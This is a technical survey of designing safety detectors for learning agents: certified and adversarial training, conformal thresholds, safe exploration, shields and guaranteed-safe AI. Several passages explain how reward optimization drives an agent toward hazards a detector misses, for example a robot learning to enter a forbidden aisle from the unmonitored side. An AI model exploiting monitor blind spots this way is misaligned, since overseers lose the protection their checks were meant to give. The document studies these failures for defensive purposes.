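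| Training | ε | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Right despite attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 91.3% | – | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Certified (IBP) | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| Certified (IBP) | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |

The zeros are rough because they cover only the first ten pictures, none of which the verifier could prove robust in 1,000 seconds each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a larger check, in which a verifier proved 1.2% of 500 pictures robust at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These failures do not show that the networks are fragile. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network could be truly robust on anywhere from almost none to 72% of pictures.

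The two checkers almost agree on the certified networks. At 2/255, only 0.1% of pictures survive the attack but lack a proof. A false alarm raises the loss just as a real hazard does, so training makes both rarer. An agent similarly avoided detector A's systematic false alarms, but here the network itself becomes easier to check, partly because fewer neurons switch on or off within the permitted range of inputs. Such neurons make bounds loose and exact verification slow. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many of them after interval training as after a strong form of adversarial training.

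The remaining failures are systematic. On 93 of 10,000 digits, all six certified training methods failed at ε = 0.1. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such digits.

Training for provability accounts for most of the lost accuracy. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.6 points compared with ordinary training, and interval training lowers it by another 30.2. The loss is much smaller on easy tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval training reached 98.9% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training.

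Some of the reported loss was also due to poor tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the best combinations of accuracy and proved share. For one older method at 2/255, they raised accuracy from 67.6% to 76.3% and the proved share from 57.1% to 60.9%. But they also found that the field's habit of tuning on the test pictures inflates results. Tuning on separate pictures gave worse combinations for every method they tested at 2/255.

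### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it repeats a multi-step attack for every batch of pictures. A one-step attack takes much less, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes robust to that attack and almost nothing else.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist the one-step attack. Pan then repeated the training, saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged pictures rose from 73% to 80%. An engineer watching only the training figures would have seen an improvement. Even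 accuracy under a three-step attack misleadingly rose to 86%.

The one-step attack had stopped finding the network's weak points. Before the collapse, the cosine between its direction and that of a multi-step attack was 0.82, where 1 means the same direction. Afterward the cosine was 0, meaning the two directions were perpendicular.

To find out why training did not correct the problem, Pan moved gradually from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. The collapsed network did not have a lower training loss. The network could drift toward missed hazards because the loss barely penalized the move, whereas in the earlier cases missed hazards spread because they earned extra reward. The drift was probably not just random, since Pan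 also reports that in plain one-step training it has a persistent direction and eventually moves the running average too.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* offers a competing account.

The 2026 paper compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger, and argues that the network overfits to the attack's pattern in the same way.

*SORA* (2026) lists several remedies, including random starting points for the attack, variable step sizes and extra penalties in the loss. Pan instead runs a ten-step attack on separate pictures after each pass and resets the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped. When Pan added this guard to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, none of the guarded runs collapsed. The guard fails with plain one-step training, where the average drifts too. It also relies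 on another attack search, so it misses failures that ten steps do not find.

Certified training cannot collapse in this way on its training images, because if a sound bound shows a positive margin for an image, the network is robust on that image against any attack.

### The paradox of certified training

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though they raise fewer false alarms on a given network. The researchers measured the tightness of five methods on one ordinary MNIST network, then used each method to train a network at ε = 0.3. A higher tightness score means that the method could prove more on the ordinary network.

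| Bounding method | Tightness | Proved robust after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The comparison with hBox is especially puzzling because hBox can prove everything IBP can prove about the same network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that hBox's best possible result is therefore at least as good as IBP's. Since its actual result was worse, training must have failed to find the best weights. They propose two causes for this failure.

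The first is discontinuity. CROWN replaces each neuron's bent response with straight lines above and below it, and switches between two lower lines depending on the neuron's input range. In a small example, the network outputs max(0, x + w) + 1, where x runs from −1 to 1 and w is a weight. CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 when w is zero or slightly negative, but drops to almost 0 as soon as w is positive. Training follows the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect such a jump.

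The second is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If only the first layer's weights change, and they change along a straight line, interval bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with three weighted layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter methods, but improving one property often made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

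Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this explanation by smoothing the loss. They replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random nearby settings, which removes jumps and flattens small dips. They then checked every network with the same exact verifier. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 pictures proved robust, for a small three-layer network:

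| Bounds used in training | ε | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| CROWN | 2/255 | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| CROWN | 8/255 | 23.0% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, the tighter bounds perform better at both limits, which supports the proposed causes. At 8/255, however, IBP with the ordinary loss is still the best of the four. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large changes require the stronger restrictions that loose bounds impose on a network, but they do not settle whether the paradox has further causes. A faster version of smoothing worked on five-layer networks, but CROWN was too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network that most studies use.

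### Training on both signals

An attack underestimates the worst case and a bound overestimates it, so a mixture can come closer than either. In the tiny network, the attack found a margin of 3 and the interval bound gave −2. Giving the attack a weight of 0.6 and the bound 0.4 yields

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1,

which is the true lowest margin. In a real network nobody knows the right weights, so researchers find them by trial.

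Current methods mix the signals in several ways. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR uses an attack to find a bad point and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Two newer methods add a teacher, a network already trained adversarially. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, in which the new network learns to match the teacher's predictions even when an attack has changed the picture.

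| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Proved robust, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Proved robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

The first two rows come from Mao and colleagues, and the retuned SABR from Kaulen and colleagues. At 2/255, mixing greatly improves both accuracy and the share of pictures proved robust. At 8/255, it raises accuracy by 5 to 7 points but barely raises the share proved robust. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large limits has stalled. SortNet, a network whose structure limits how much its output can change, does better at 8/255, with 54.8% accuracy and 40.4% of pictures proved robust, according to Melis and colleagues.

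The mixed loss is not a sound signal, because it can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The guarantee still holds because a sound verifier checks the finished network. But training still needs to give the bound some weight. When Melis and colleagues gradually reduced that weight on a harder set of pictures, the share of pictures with a proof rose at first and then dropped sharply, while ordinary accuracy kept rising.

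### Controllers with a proof of stability

A neural controller resembles the agents in earlier sections more than a classifier does, because its actions affect the next state. Engineers may want proof that it will bring a system, such as a swinging pendulum, to rest at a target. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of remaining energy. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, so the hazards are states where V does not fall.

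*PolarNet* (2026) describes the usual training scheme. One network learns to control the system while another learns V. A search finds states that violate the conditions on V, called counterexamples, and adds them to the training set. Training continues until the search finds no more. If the search is an attack, it may have missed some counterexamples, so a sound verifier has to check the whole region.

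Suppose a controller halves the distance x to the target at each step, and V = x². For x between 2 and 5, interval arithmetic puts the new value of V between 1 and 6.25 and the old one between 4 and 25. The change could be as high as 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, so a verifier using these bounds cannot rule out a rise. If it splits the region at 3.5, the highest possible change is about −0.9 in the lower half and −6 in the upper half, which proves that V falls throughout the region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a verifier can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once. Splitting does not help at the target, where V is already zero and cannot fall, so they allow a small tolerance there.

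*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a heuristic search for counterexamples, then a formal solver. If the solver rejects the controller, the counterexamples it found go into the training set. This method produced a certified controller for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, using networks with a single hidden layer of 80 neurons.

If false alarms enter the training set as counterexamples, the networks have to change their behavior in states where nothing was wrong. *Hyperlyve* (2026) avoids this with an exact verifier, which also shows when training can stop. In one check of a pendulum controller, the verifier found fifteen real counterexamples spread across the region.

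Counterexamples alone may not be enough to get training started. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports that training the controller and V together from random weights often fails. Its method first trains the controller to imitate a simple linear one, then trains V for that controller, and only then trains the two together.

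### Hazards without a formal definition

A bound can be computed only for a hazard that someone can write as a formula over a known set of inputs. For a classifier, the hazard is a negative margin somewhere within ε of the input, and for a controller, it is a function V that does not decrease when it should. Nobody has such a formula for "the assistant misleads the user", so certified training can't be used against that hazard. It could still apply to parts of an agent's behavior that people can define exactly, such as a robot's speed near an obstacle, if the network is small enough to verify.

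An attack search needs much less, because someone only has to recognize a failure after the search has found it. A person or another model can often do that, though they can make mistakes. Adversarial training is therefore easier to apply to language models, but it brings the risk that a model becomes robust only to the search used in training. Testing with the same search would not reveal this, just as the one-step attack did not reveal the collapse in Pan's networks.

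A formal definition can also leave out changes that matter. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on digits altered in 15 ways that the limit ε does not cover. Certified training helped with many of these alterations, but both certified and adversarial training failed when the brightness changed, even though a person could still read the digits easily.

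## Can a learned detector be sound and stay sound?

When nobody can write a formula for a hazard, a designer can still train a detector on labeled examples. A finite set of examples doesn't show which other states are dangerous, so the designer also has to assume something about those states. The detector is sound only if that assumption is true.

### Learning a rectangle

Suppose a warehouse robot is safe whenever its speed and load both stay within certain limits, but the designer doesn't know them. On a graph of speed against load, the safe region is a rectangle. The designer has a list of combinations that human operators have used safely. The detector permits everything inside the smallest rectangle around those points and flags everything else.

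This detector misses no hazards, because the true safe region is a rectangle containing all the points and so must contain the smallest such rectangle. This holds for any number of examples, and additional examples only reduce false alarms.

A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples needed. Suppose the examples are a random sample of the safe cases that the robot will meet, and the designer wants a false-alarm rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Just inside each edge of the true rectangle, draw a strip that contains a share ε/4 of the safe cases. If every strip contains an example, the learned rectangle reaches into all four strips. The false alarms then all lie within the strips, which hold at most a share ε of the safe cases. The probability that n examples all fall outside a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/4). For four strips, the total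 is at most 4e^(−nε/4), and this is no more than δ if

n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 80 × ln 80, or about 351 examples.

The guarantee fails if the safe region is not a rectangle. A heavily loaded robot usually takes longer to stop, so the safe speed probably depends on the load. Suppose operators have safely driven the robot at 2 meters per second with 10 kilograms and at 0.5 meters per second with 200 kilograms. The smallest rectangle around these two points also includes 2 meters per second with 200 kilograms, which may well be a hazard. More safe examples cannot exclude that combination, because they can only enlarge the rectangle. An agent that gets more reward for fast, heavy deliveries will learn to use it.

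A designer who is unsure of the shape can build the detector to permit only the states that are safe under every candidate region that fits the examples. The sound learner with ten candidate rules did the same. But if the safe region could have any shape, only the examples themselves meet that condition, and the detector has to flag everything else. The labels must also be right, since one hazard labeled as safe stretches the rectangle to include it.

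### What a test without misses establishes

A designer can also train a detector without any such assumption and then test it on known hazards. If its true miss rate is m, it catches n independent hazards in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with a test that has no misses. This rate is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3.

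If a detector catches all 300 hazards in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, and if it catches all 3,000 in a larger test, the rate could still be 0.1%. Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code on 52 real dangerous actions. Even if it had caught all of them, its true miss rate could have been as high as 5.6%. No number of tests can show that the miss rate is zero, and in the example of the thousand plans, even a 1% miss rate gave little protection under strong optimization.

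The hazards in the test also have to be independent. If a tester writes 300 variations of one dangerous request, a detector that recognizes this type of request will catch them all, and the tester will learn little about how it handles other types.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Most learned detectors score each case and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends conformal risk control, a method of choosing thresholds that works however the detector computes its scores.

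Suppose a designer has 99 hazards that were not used in training and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. The designer sorts the 99 by score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest, so that the detector misses four. If a new hazard comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n hazards and a target miss rate of α, the threshold must satisfy

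(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With fewer than 19 hazards, no threshold meets a 5% target, and the detector has to flag everything.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 hazards that the designer might have collected. For about one set in ten, the true miss rate will be above 8%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5% can allow only one miss among the 99.

The miss rate is also an average over different kinds of hazards. Suppose 95% of the robot's trips through the forbidden aisle start from the south and 5% from the north, and the detector misses all those from the north. Its miss rate is 5%, as the designer intended. But training rewards the trips that the detector misses, and once the robot always enters from the north, the miss rate is 100%. The 3/n bound fails in the same way because it describes only the hazards that the old policy produced. This kind of shift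 defeated the early Road Runner blocker and reduced the accuracy of monitors in the cheating experiments.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls the cause "feedback covariate shift". Each new policy depends on past data and determines what data comes next, so the observations are no longer interchangeable, which the ranking argument requires them to be.

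### Correcting for the change in policy

The designer doesn't know how the world will respond to a new policy, but can calculate how often that policy would choose each action. Prinster and colleagues use this to estimate its risk from data collected under an older, safe policy. If ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

average of ℓ under the new policy = average of (π_new/π_safe) × ℓ under the safe policy,

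where π_new and π_safe are the probabilities of the chosen action under each policy.

Suppose that in 1,000 deliveries under the safe policy, the robot used the north entrance 50 times, with 10 violations, and the south entrance 950 times, with none. A new policy would use the north entrance for 20% of deliveries, four times as often. Each northern delivery therefore counts four times, and the estimated risk is 4 × 10/1,000 = 4%. With a tolerance of 5%, the robot could use the north entrance up to five times as often as under the safe policy, or somewhat less to allow for sampling error.

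Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio of the two probabilities at a value β. They start with cautious values and raise β only as long as every policy checked so far stays within the tolerance. Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would bias the choice toward policies whose risk the data happens to understate. Once β is set, the agent draws actions from the new policy and rejects some to keep the ratio below the cap. Prinster and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected violation rate within the tolerance, even with limited data. In experiments on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit on risk could improve the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that could not be made.

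The method assumes that the environment stays the same. It also needs a record of the true violations. If the record comes from a detector that misses every northern violation, the 10 violations are missing from it, and reweighting can't recover them. The record also has no data on actions that the safe policy never takes, so the agent can't use this method to discover them.

The guarantee is again an average over possible data sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* points out that it may not hold for the particular data set a designer has, and aims for a bound that holds with high probability. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* keeps the old threshold but adds an offset for how far the new policy could change the scores. If training changes the policy a lot between calibrations, the offset may have to be large, which causes more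 false alarms.

### Expanding from a safe starting point

Another approach is to start with a small region that is known to be safe and extend it a little at a time. This needs an assumption about how quickly conditions can become dangerous.

The warehouse robot has 1 meter to stop on a dry floor, so it is safe up to 2 meters per second. At speed v, it stops with a clearance of 1 − v²/4 meters. The designer doesn't know this formula, but can measure the clearance at any speed the robot tries. The designer assumes that each extra meter per second reduces the clearance by at most L meters. Under this assumption, if the clearance is c meters at some speed, the robot is also safe at any speed up to c/L meters per second faster. For speeds below 2 meters per second, the smallest correct value of L is 1.

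Let the robot start at 1 meter per second, where the clearance is 0.75 meters, and change its speed in steps of 0.25.

| Assumed L | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Permits 2.5 m/s, where the robot needs 1.56 meters to stop and crashes |
| 1 | Expands to 1.75 m/s and stops there |
| 2 | Expands to 1.5 m/s and stops there |
| 4 | Never gets past 1 m/s |

Setting L too low causes missed hazards, and setting it too high causes permanent false alarms. In this small example, even with the correct value, the result stops short of the true limit.

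SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every point, including untried ones. It permits a point if the pessimistic end of its margin of error is safe. It then considers the permitted points that might give the highest reward or help expand the permitted region, and tries the one with the widest margin of error.

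Instead of L, SafeOpt needs an upper bound B on the function's norm, which measures roughly how sharply the function can bend. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) restates the theorem that SafeOpt is safe with high probability if the true function has the assumed form and its norm is at most B. Under the same assumptions, it is certain to be safe if there is no measurement noise. But according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it currently seems impossible to derive B from realistic prior knowledge. Setting B too low can easily lead to safety violations, and setting it very high can leave the algorithm stuck.

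Researchers have tried several ways around this problem:

- *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes LoSBO, which uses a bound like L together with a bound on measurement noise. Engineers may find these easier to judge, though *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that both are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm.
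- *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data as the algorithm runs. It also lets the norm differ between regions, so that the agent can explore faster where the function is smooth.
- The 2025 paper that objects to LoSBO deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.
- The 2023 paper gives up on zero violations and uses conformal prediction to keep their rate near a chosen target.

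Estimating the norm from data still requires an assumption, because a function can look smooth at every point the agent has tried and drop steeply between two of them. The estimates also tend to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Earlier work found that the norm of a function fitted to the data is smaller than the true norm.

### Cost functions that overestimate danger

Some training methods favor soundness by erring toward false alarms. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) train a detector on feedback about whole stretches of behavior, which takes less work than labeling every state. An evaluator marks a stretch as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Every state in a stretch gets the stretch's label, and the detector flags a state if more than half of its labels are "unsafe".

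A truly unsafe state makes every stretch it appears in unsafe, so all its labels are "unsafe" and the detector flags it. The detector also flags a safe hallway if the robot goes on to fall down the stairs in six of the ten stretches where the hallway appears. The learned cost of a policy is therefore never lower than its true cost, and any policy that stays within its safety budget under the learned detector also stays within it in reality.

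The proof assumes that every state has appeared in the feedback and that the evaluator makes no mistakes. In practice, a neural network replaces the count of labels, and the agent keeps reaching new states as it learns. Chirra and colleagues therefore request feedback whenever the agent's behavior includes enough unfamiliar states. In their comparison, this worked better than requesting feedback on randomly chosen behavior or on cases where the detector was unsure.

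The table compares agents trained with the learned detector and agents trained with the true cost function, on four simulated tasks where no violations were allowed.

| Task | Reward, true cost | Violations, true cost | Reward, learned cost | Violations, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 | 0.8% | 9.4 | 0.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 0.4% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
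| Walker2d | 2,947 | 0.2% | 2,783 | 0.05% |

In three of the four tasks, agents with the learned detector committed fewer violations and earned less reward than agents with the true cost, as one would expect from a detector with false alarms. The comparison exaggerates the loss of reward because the figures for the true cost come from the best run, while those for the learned cost are averages over six runs. Agents with the true cost also violated the limit, so some of the violations come from the training method and not from the detector.

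In a driving simulator, an untrained agent was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long stretch of driving as unsafe and the detector would have learned nothing, so Chirra and colleagues had to collect feedback on single states instead. They also tried to offset the false alarms in Car Circle by raising the safety budget. This increased the reward, but safety is guaranteed only if the budget is raised by no more than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance. A computer script supplied all the feedback, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when human evaluators make mistakes.

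### Shields built from learned models

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shield against bad states, computed from a model, remains sound if the model includes every transition that can really happen, even if their probabilities are unknown. If the model can leave some transitions out, hard guarantees are generally impossible.

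A designer who tolerates some risk does need the transition probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate them while the agent learns. They assume that the possible transitions are known, count how often each one occurs, and compute an interval for its probability. Suppose an action's risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. As the agent collects data, the intervals shrink and the two shields become more alike.

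But a robust shield can keep the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the shield's false alarms. It treats actions the agent has hardly tried the same way as actions known to be dangerous. In early tests, the shield could keep the agent out of large safe areas. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. Without these random steps, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. As in apple tasting, correcting false alarms means entering some real hazards.

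In one environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The table shows average results over 100 runs.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Learned, standard intervals | 8.3 | 3.9% |
| Learned, intervals with a statistical guarantee | −2.6 | 0.0% |

The guaranteed intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence. They need more data to become narrow, so the shield stays strict and the agent's reward is negative.

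A robust shield was not always safe. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, the final policy with the standard intervals was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. The shield rarely found an action that met the limit, so it usually chose the one that looked least risky. A familiar route has narrow intervals, so it can look safer than an untried route that is actually safer. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked 100 steps ahead, but when it looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, it let the agent take the risky road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe.

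Perception adds more uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) considers a car whose neural network estimates an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead. If accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The paper's shield makes such an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. The paper proves that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original, with safety calculated from the network's probabilities. If the network wrongly classifies the road as clear, the shield won't make accelerating less likely.

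### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper led by David Dalrymple, proposes to make all such assumptions explicit. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
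- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A proof of this kind can stay valid longer than a test result. If the verifier checks every action before the agent takes it, the guarantee holds for any policy, so training can't invalidate it by changing the policy. But the proof covers only hazards in the model, and training can still lead the agent to a rewarding hazard that the model leaves out.

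The designer may also be unsure which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes searching for cautious but plausible theories and rejecting an action if they predict too high a probability of harm. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0%, 2% and 60%. The average risk is 0.78%, so a detector that averages would allow the action under a 1% limit. A detector that applies the limit separately to every theory with a probability of at least 1% would block it. This second approach is a graded version of permitting only what every candidate rule classifies as safe. It works only if the theories considered include one close to the truth, and it needs enough computing power to estimate the probability of each theory.

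Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where hazards occur. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

People are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. We also lack the necessary measurements, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A chatbot's designer can't even tell which people to model, because a user could post an answer anywhere.

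The main reply is that a world model can be nondeterministic. It can allow for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, just as the shield for the hot water tank allowed for every possible flow. A robot's model could allow for a person walking out from behind any shelf at up to 2 meters per second. This over-approximates human behavior, so it preserves soundness but causes false alarms. It works well when physical limits restrict what people can do, but few such limits apply to what a reader can do with a chatbot's answer. If the model allows for any use of the answer, almost every useful answer could lead to harm, and a sound detector would have to flag nearly all of them.

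Another reply is to prove something narrower. A commenter on Dickson's article says that the proposals are about questions such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain pathogens, and that answering them doesn't require simulating a body. Such a proof is far more realistic, but it doesn't cover a new pathogen missing from the list. Defenders add that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This helps more with proving that a program resists attack than with proving that it can't harm anything else, which would require a model of every other system the program might affect.

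In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. That can still be worthwhile if the model is easier to inspect than a neural network with billions of parameters. This is plausible for a braking robot, since engineers can measure floors and brakes, but nobody has a model of how a chatbot affects its users.

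The largest test of the idea has become less ambitious. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI program in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The program aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA canceled the part that would have trained specialized AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

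In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, current director Nora Ammann writes that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modeling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The program now starts with cybersecurity, where the object to be verified is itself a formal text. In an earlier American military research program, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools improve.

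AI has meanwhile become much better at writing proofs, as Claude Opus 5.5's cheap proofs of software bugs illustrate. This makes the verifier's job easier, but Dickson's main objections concern the other two components. Ammann likewise expects that as proofs become routine, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. The plan includes monitors that compare what a system observes with what its model allows. On the wet warehouse floor, such a monitor could detect that the robot was braking at half the expected rate, but only after the robot had braked there.

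## Which errors should a designer accept, and can two detectors be combined?

When a designer has no proof that an action is safe, a detector can at best give a probability that it is hazardous. The designer must then decide how high that probability can be before the system blocks the action. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

Let p be the probability that the action is hazardous, B the cost of blocking a safe action, and C the cost of letting a hazard through. Blocking costs something only if the action was safe, so its average cost is (1 − p)B. Allowing the action costs pC on average. Blocking is cheaper when pC > (1 − p)B, which means

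p > B/(B + C).

If the two errors are equally bad, the designer should block any action that is more than 50% likely to be hazardous. If allowing a hazard is 999 times as bad as blocking a safe action, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the designer should block even an action that is 99.8% likely to be safe.

The table applies the same penalties to the two detectors from the thousand-plan example. It shows each detector's total penalty for all errors over the 1,000 plans, with each blocked safe plan counting as 1 point.

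| Detector | Errors | Total cost if a hazard costs 9 | Total cost if a hazard costs 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 300 false alarms | 300 | 300 |
| B (complete) | 20 missed hazards | 180 | 19,980 |
| Flags everything | 900 false alarms | 900 | 900 |
| Flags nothing | 100 missed hazards | 900 | 99,900 |

Detector A is the better choice once a hazard costs more than 15 blocked plans. Above 45, detector B is worse than blocking everything.

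### Why training undermines the rule

p is 2.2% for an agent that picks at random among the 920 plans that detector B lets through. If the penalty for a hazard is 9 points, the threshold is 10% and the rule allows all 920 plans.

Training changes p. In the earlier calculation with KL regularization, optimization multiplied the odds of a missed hazard by e^(b/β). Those odds start at 1 to 45, and a threshold of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a fivefold increase reaches the threshold, which happens when b/β is about 1.6. Beyond that point, a designer following the rule would block plans that it used to allow, although the detector and the costs have not changed.

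A designer who relies on an unsound detector therefore has to keep re-estimating p from the agent's own behavior as training continues. This is unnecessary with a sound detector, because p is zero among the actions it lets through, whatever the agent has learned.

### Which error is cheaper?

False alarms are usually the better error to accept when harm is irreversible, because C then includes everything the agent could have achieved afterward. Suppose the warehouse robot gives up 4 points by avoiding the short aisle, and a crash there would destroy it. With 10,000 deliveries left at 6 points each, a crash loses at least 60,000 points, and the threshold is 0.007%. With ten deliveries left, the threshold is about 6%, provided that the crash harms nothing else.

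The rule also assumes that harms add up, which is reasonable when people can repair or pay for them. But if each action carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one hazard in 1,000 independent actions is 63%. If even one hazard is unacceptable, the permitted risk per action has to fall as the number of actions grows. Strong optimization is another reason to accept false alarms, because it makes missed hazards more common.

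Misses are easier to accept when the harm is reversible, when training does little to push the agent toward the hazards the detector misses, or when false alarms would block actions the task depends on. Misses may also be preferable to false alarms when people have to act on the flags, because they stop paying attention to a detector whose alarms are usually false.

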